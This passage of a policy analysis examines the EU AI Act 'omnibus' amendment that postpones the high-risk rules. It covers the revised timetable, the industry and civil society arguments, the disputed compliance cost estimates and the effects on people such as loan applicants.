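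| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for Annex I systems; equivalent requirements for machinery |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

The last date matters because of the exemption for systems already on the market. Spain wanted all older high-risk systems to comply by August 2030, even if their providers never changed them, and warned that they would otherwise escape effective oversight. The final law kept that deadline only for systems intended for public authorities. A bank can therefore keep using an unchanged credit-scoring system that went on sale before December 2027 without the high-risk rules ever applying to it.

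The law changes little about what providers must do for systems that fall under the rules. It leaves the list of uses in Annex III unchanged, and the core requirements on risk management, data, documentation and human oversight are almost the same. The earlier bans, such as the one on social scoring, still apply.

Developers of general-purpose AI models, whose duties already applied, got no delay. For them, the amendment changes only how the Commission handles the codes of practice they can use to show compliance. The Commission must publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate, but can no longer make a code generally binding by approving it in a legal act.

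## The arguments of supporters and critics

Hardly anyone denied that the standards were late. Supporters and critics disagreed about whether that was a reason to postpone the rules, and about who would gain or lose from a delay.

### Complying without standards

DIGITALEUROPE, the European digital industry's main association, argued for a delay in its February position paper, *AI omnibus* (2026), writing that compliance "is not realistically possible" without standards, guidance and working authorities. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), the analysis published with the proposal, reports that in one Commission consultation, 77.5% of the companies developing AI named the timetable, given the missing support, as their main difficulty.

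Taken literally, the claim is wrong, because standards are voluntary, as the Commission acknowledged in the same document. It is hard to dispute the more modest claim that complying without standards costs more and carries more legal risk. Caroli argues in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that governments' delays in building national enforcement structures were an even bigger problem than the standards, because the law cannot work without those structures.

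Industry groups disagreed on how to set the starting dates for the high-risk rules. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, wanted them tied to the availability of standards and guidance, according to a briefing by the European Parliament's research service. The German AI association, KI Bundesverband, also welcomed such a link in *Digital Omnibus stärkt europäische KI-Unternehmen* (2025). The telecom groups Connect Europe and GSMA wanted a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, and the German industry federation BDI asked for fixed dates instead.

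If companies can't comply without standards, only a conditional delay, lasting until the standards are ready, solves their problem. A company that prefers a fixed date accepts that it may have to comply without them. The preference for fixed dates therefore suggests that many companies feared an unpredictable deadline more than missing standards. A purely conditional delay would also give companies less reason to finish the standards quickly, because they supply many of the experts who draft them and the law could not start until the drafting was done. The Commission's backstop dates limited that risk.

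DIGITALEUROPE says that companies typically need at least 12 months to build a standard into their products and procedures once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal. The Annex III rules are due to start on 2 December 2027, so the standards needed to be cited by 2 December 2026, but only one was. By the industry's estimate, the new date is too early for most of the requirements, which makes another request for delay likely.

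Better guidance would have solved part of the problem without any change to the law. When the Commission consulted small and medium-sized companies, 30% named uncertainty about which rules applied to them as a difficulty, while only 18% named access to standards, guidance or other tools. Companies cannot use a technical standard to determine whether their product is high-risk. The Commission's classification guidelines were supposed to help them do that, but they were also late.

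### The economic case

More than 50 European and national business associations signed DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), which called for a quick, separate delay and linked lighter regulation to both competitiveness and digital sovereignty. The day after, DIGITALEUROPE's director general put a price on the Act: Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, had €31 billion in the headline, but gave neither a source nor a period for it. The number probably goes back to Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, a study for the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank. The Commission's estimates are far lower, but the figures measure different things:

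| Estimate | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| €68–204 million (European Commission) | Extra cost of following the high-risk rules without standards, which the delay would avoid | Per year |
| €297.2–433.2 million (European Commission) | All the savings the Commission could put a number on in its AI proposal | Per year |
| €3.3 billion (Bonefeld-Dahl) | Complying with the AI Act | Per year |
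| €31 billion (Mueller) | Cost to the economy of the whole Act, as first proposed in 2021 | Five years |

Mueller's €31 billion estimate is not credible. He took data from a study that researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank, had helped write for the Commission. They objected in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that he seemed to apply a 17% compliance cost to all spending on AI, although they expected only about 10% of systems to be high-risk. The 17% was also meant for companies that did none of the required work already. Correcting only the first mistake cuts the estimate to about €3 billion over five years, or €620 million a year, which is close to the Commission's upper estimate of €600 million a year for compliance and checks. Tech Monitor reported that the Commission called Mueller's figure "flawed", but that the Center for Data Innovation stood by it.

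Even a correct figure for the cost of the Act would not measure the savings from a delay, because companies still have to comply later. The Commission does estimate those savings, at €68–204 million, but the evidence is thin. Commission staff asked companies that had pledged to follow parts of the Act early how much more compliance would cost without standards. The survey received 44 responses overall, but the percentages reported for this question are only possible if 15 or 30 companies answered it. From these answers, staff estimated an average increase of 34% and applied it to their 2021 cost estimates.

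The 34% is given without explanation, but it can be reproduced by taking the middle of each range that companies chose, counting "over 80%" as exactly 80%, and treating the 40% of respondents who gave no figure as if their costs would not rise. Leaving those respondents out gives about 57%, and savings of roughly €113–340 million. However, the Commission lists the saving as yearly, and a delay of 12 or 16 months cannot produce it indefinitely. If the standards still aren't ready when the rules start, companies will pay the extra cost after all.

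The timetable accounts for between a quarter and a half of the total savings in the proposal. The biggest item is €222.75 million from dropping the duty to train staff in AI. The Commission calculated this figure by assuming that each of 222,750 companies would save €1,000. Companies will probably save less, because the final law kept a weaker version of the duty.

The stakes can be much higher for a single small company. The joint statement puts the initial cost of a high-risk system at up to €319,000, or €600,000 with certification and staff, while the Commission's figure for a company that follows standard business procedures is around €10,000. Much of the gap depends on whether the company already has a quality management system. CEPS estimated that building one from scratch has a one-time cost of €193,000 to €330,000. A start-up selling its first hiring tool could face that cost, while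 a medical device maker should already have such a system because medical device law requires it.

Bonefeld-Dahl also describes a factory where animals kept setting off the safety barriers at night. The manufacturer developed an AI camera that could tell animals from people, but gave up after looking at what the AI Act would require. The company is anonymous, but if the story is accurate, it supports changing the rules rather than delaying them, because the same duties would have applied to the camera a year later. EFAMA, the association of European asset managers, thought the package unlikely to set off "a meaningful wave of AI-driven innovation" on its own.

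### What people lose in the meantime

Before the Commission published its proposal, civil society groups and trade unions wrote a public letter demanding an immediate halt to any attempt to reopen the Act or the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. The European consumer organisation BEUC later objected to the delay. After the deal, nine organisations including Amnesty International and Access Now wrote a joint analysis. *The AI Omnibus*, AlgorithmWatch's summary of that analysis, argues that harmful systems can now reach the market and stay in use for longer without the full safeguards.

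Spain and the Netherlands had reportedly objected to a delay on similar grounds in November 2025. According to Agence Europe's *AI omnibus, European Commission confident of agreement*, their later resistance in the negotiations concerned a different issue, Parliament's plan to move all the product laws in Annex I out of the Act's direct scope. Denmark also opposed that plan, although it wanted the new dates agreed quickly.

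The delay affects, for example, banks that use AI systems to decide who gets a loan. The high-risk rules for these systems were due to start in August 2026 and now start in December 2027. Under these rules, the company that developed the system must test it for bias, document how it works and design it so that a person can overrule it. The bank must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it and tell applicants that it uses the system. A rejected applicant can ask what part the system played.

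The applicant still has other rights. The GDPR restricts decisions made entirely by machines. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. EU law also forbids lenders to discriminate by sex or ethnic origin. Since 20 November 2026, a new consumer credit directive has required member states to give applicants a right to an explanation and to human review when a lender assesses them automatically.

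So "unprotected" is too strong, at least for loans. But most of these rights help only after a decision, and only if the applicant suspects that something went wrong. Someone whose score is low because of where they live may never find out. The AI Act requires developers to look for such patterns before selling a system and to keep records that an authority could later use as evidence. The delay postpones those checks. The existing protections may also change, because the Commission's other Omnibus proposal would amend the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

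The Commission gave two different answers on fundamental rights. In the explanatory memorandum to its proposal, it said it did not expect the amendments to change the Act's effect on those rights. In the staff document, it conceded that the benefits could come later, but called this proportionate because companies might otherwise face rules they could not follow, or could follow only at extreme cost.

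The second answer is more honest but still incomplete. Systems already on the market are exempt, so some people, such as the customers of a bank that keeps its old scoring system, will never get the benefits. This is the critics' best argument, and it gets stronger with every month of delay.

The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor took a position between the two camps in a joint opinion in January 2026. They supported the aim of fixing problems with the Act's introduction, but opposed abolishing the registration of exempted systems and weakening the staff training duty. They also wanted strict limits on using sensitive data to look for bias. Parliament and the Council moved towards them on all three points but kept the delay almost unchanged, so critics had more success with the rest of the proposal than with its timetable.

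### A rushed process and a precedent

The Commission published its proposal without an impact assessment, the study of options and effects that normally accompanies a major EU law. It said that the amendments were "technical in nature" and that there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. Yet the day before, France and Germany had publicly asked for a different delay. Austria later suggested postponing only the fines, and the final law used fixed dates instead of the Commission's mechanism. These were real alternatives, and the Commission's guidelines call for an impact assessment when there is a choice between policy options.

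The staff document is a partial substitute. It sets out the reasoning, stakeholders' views and the savings for companies and authorities, but contains no estimate of how many people the delay would affect or what it might cost them.

Time pressure is a reasonable excuse for the delay, since less than nine months remained before the rules were due to start, but a poor one for the other changes. DIGITALEUROPE wanted the Commission to separate the two, with a short law on the dates first and a proper debate about the rest afterwards. The EU had done this in 2025, when Parliament approved a delay to sustainability reporting rules less than two months after the Commission proposed it. This would also have given industry more time to win deeper cuts, which DIGITALEUROPE openly wanted. But civil society groups complained about the rush too, so a separate law on the dates would have met part of both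 sides' complaints.

AlgorithmWatch and its partners also fear a precedent. They argue that if legislators reopen new digital laws before the laws apply, powerful companies can treat implementation as "a second chance to weaken rules they dislike". The AI Act was not the first case, since sustainability reporting was also delayed in 2025, but there is good evidence for the worry. European business leaders asked for a two-year pause in July 2025 partly so that the EU could consider changing the rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). On 7 May 2026, within hours of the deal, Bitkom (2026), the German digital association, welcomed the "urgently needed" delay and asked for medical devices and radio equipment to get the same treatment as machinery, and for later transparency deadlines for companies using generative AI.

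### Who benefits: American or European companies

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track lobbying, called the Omnibus "an unprecedented attack on digital rights" and blamed the influence of Big Tech. Their suspicion of the timetable is understandable. CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include large American technology companies, asked for fixed starting dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and the law uses both.

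The matching dates prove little, because the Commission had already proposed both as backstops and DIGITALEUROPE wanted them too. European companies had also lobbied hard for relief. Airbus, ASML and Mistral backed the July 2025 letter, and the signatories of the March statement included the associations of European carmakers and medical technology firms, and ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, whose members include Siemens. The dispute that nearly prevented a deal was over industrial products, where European manufacturers have the most at stake. The big American developers of general-purpose models got no delay for the duties that apply to those models.

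The claim that the delay *mainly* serves American companies is therefore overstated. It is easier to defend the weaker objection that a delay open to every company does nothing to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign ones. The European Digital SME Alliance, which called for the delay, also said that simplification alone would not reduce this dependence, and it asked for European preference in public procurement. Few members of the European Parliament voted against the package at the committee stage, where 101 supported the report, 9 opposed it and 8 abstained.

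### After the deal

DIGITALEUROPE's press release *AI omnibus* (7 May 2026) celebrated the exemption for machinery with the words "Draghi 1, Red Tape 0". It claimed that the change would save a typical small manufacturer up to €600,000 in duplicate costs in the first year. Two months earlier, DIGITALEUROPE had used the same figure, from the same study, for the entire initial cost of complying with the high-risk rules. Machinery makers can't save that whole amount, because they will still have to meet equivalent requirements under the product law for machinery.

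The law scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU tackled the wrong problem, because the Act's faults lie mostly in its design. One set of standards has to work for hospitals, schools and the police, and a standard that suits one may be nearly meaningless for another. Manufacturers need certifiers qualified under several laws at once, and few such certifiers exist. A later deadline changes neither problem. She also argues that complicated rules favour whoever has the most lawyers, which would make them bad for small European companies and for the people they are meant to protect.

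Raposo is right that time alone will not fix the design. But the delay was meant only to avoid starting the rules before companies had the tools to follow them. She may also be too dismissive of the other changes. The new law lets certifiers already approved for a product assess its AI too, and lets the Commission remove some overlapping duties. Raposo accepts that the first change could simplify matters considerably on paper, but doubts that there will be enough qualified certifiers. The Good Lobby (2026) wrote in September that the Omnibus might have made things more complicated.

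There seems to be no survey yet of how companies have used the extra time. During the consultations, consumer groups and some standards bodies warned that delaying the rules would discourage companies from investing in compliance. Sharma, in *The EU AI Act deadline moved, vendor questionnaires will not*, expects customers to keep up some of the pressure. He argues that many companies selling AI to Europe from abroad will have to answer a buyer's questions about their systems before they hear from a regulator. A supermarket chain could, for example, refuse to buy a CV-scoring tool until it has seen the bias tests. This is plausible for large, careful buyers, but it is a prediction, and nobody has yet counted how many buyers ask such questions.
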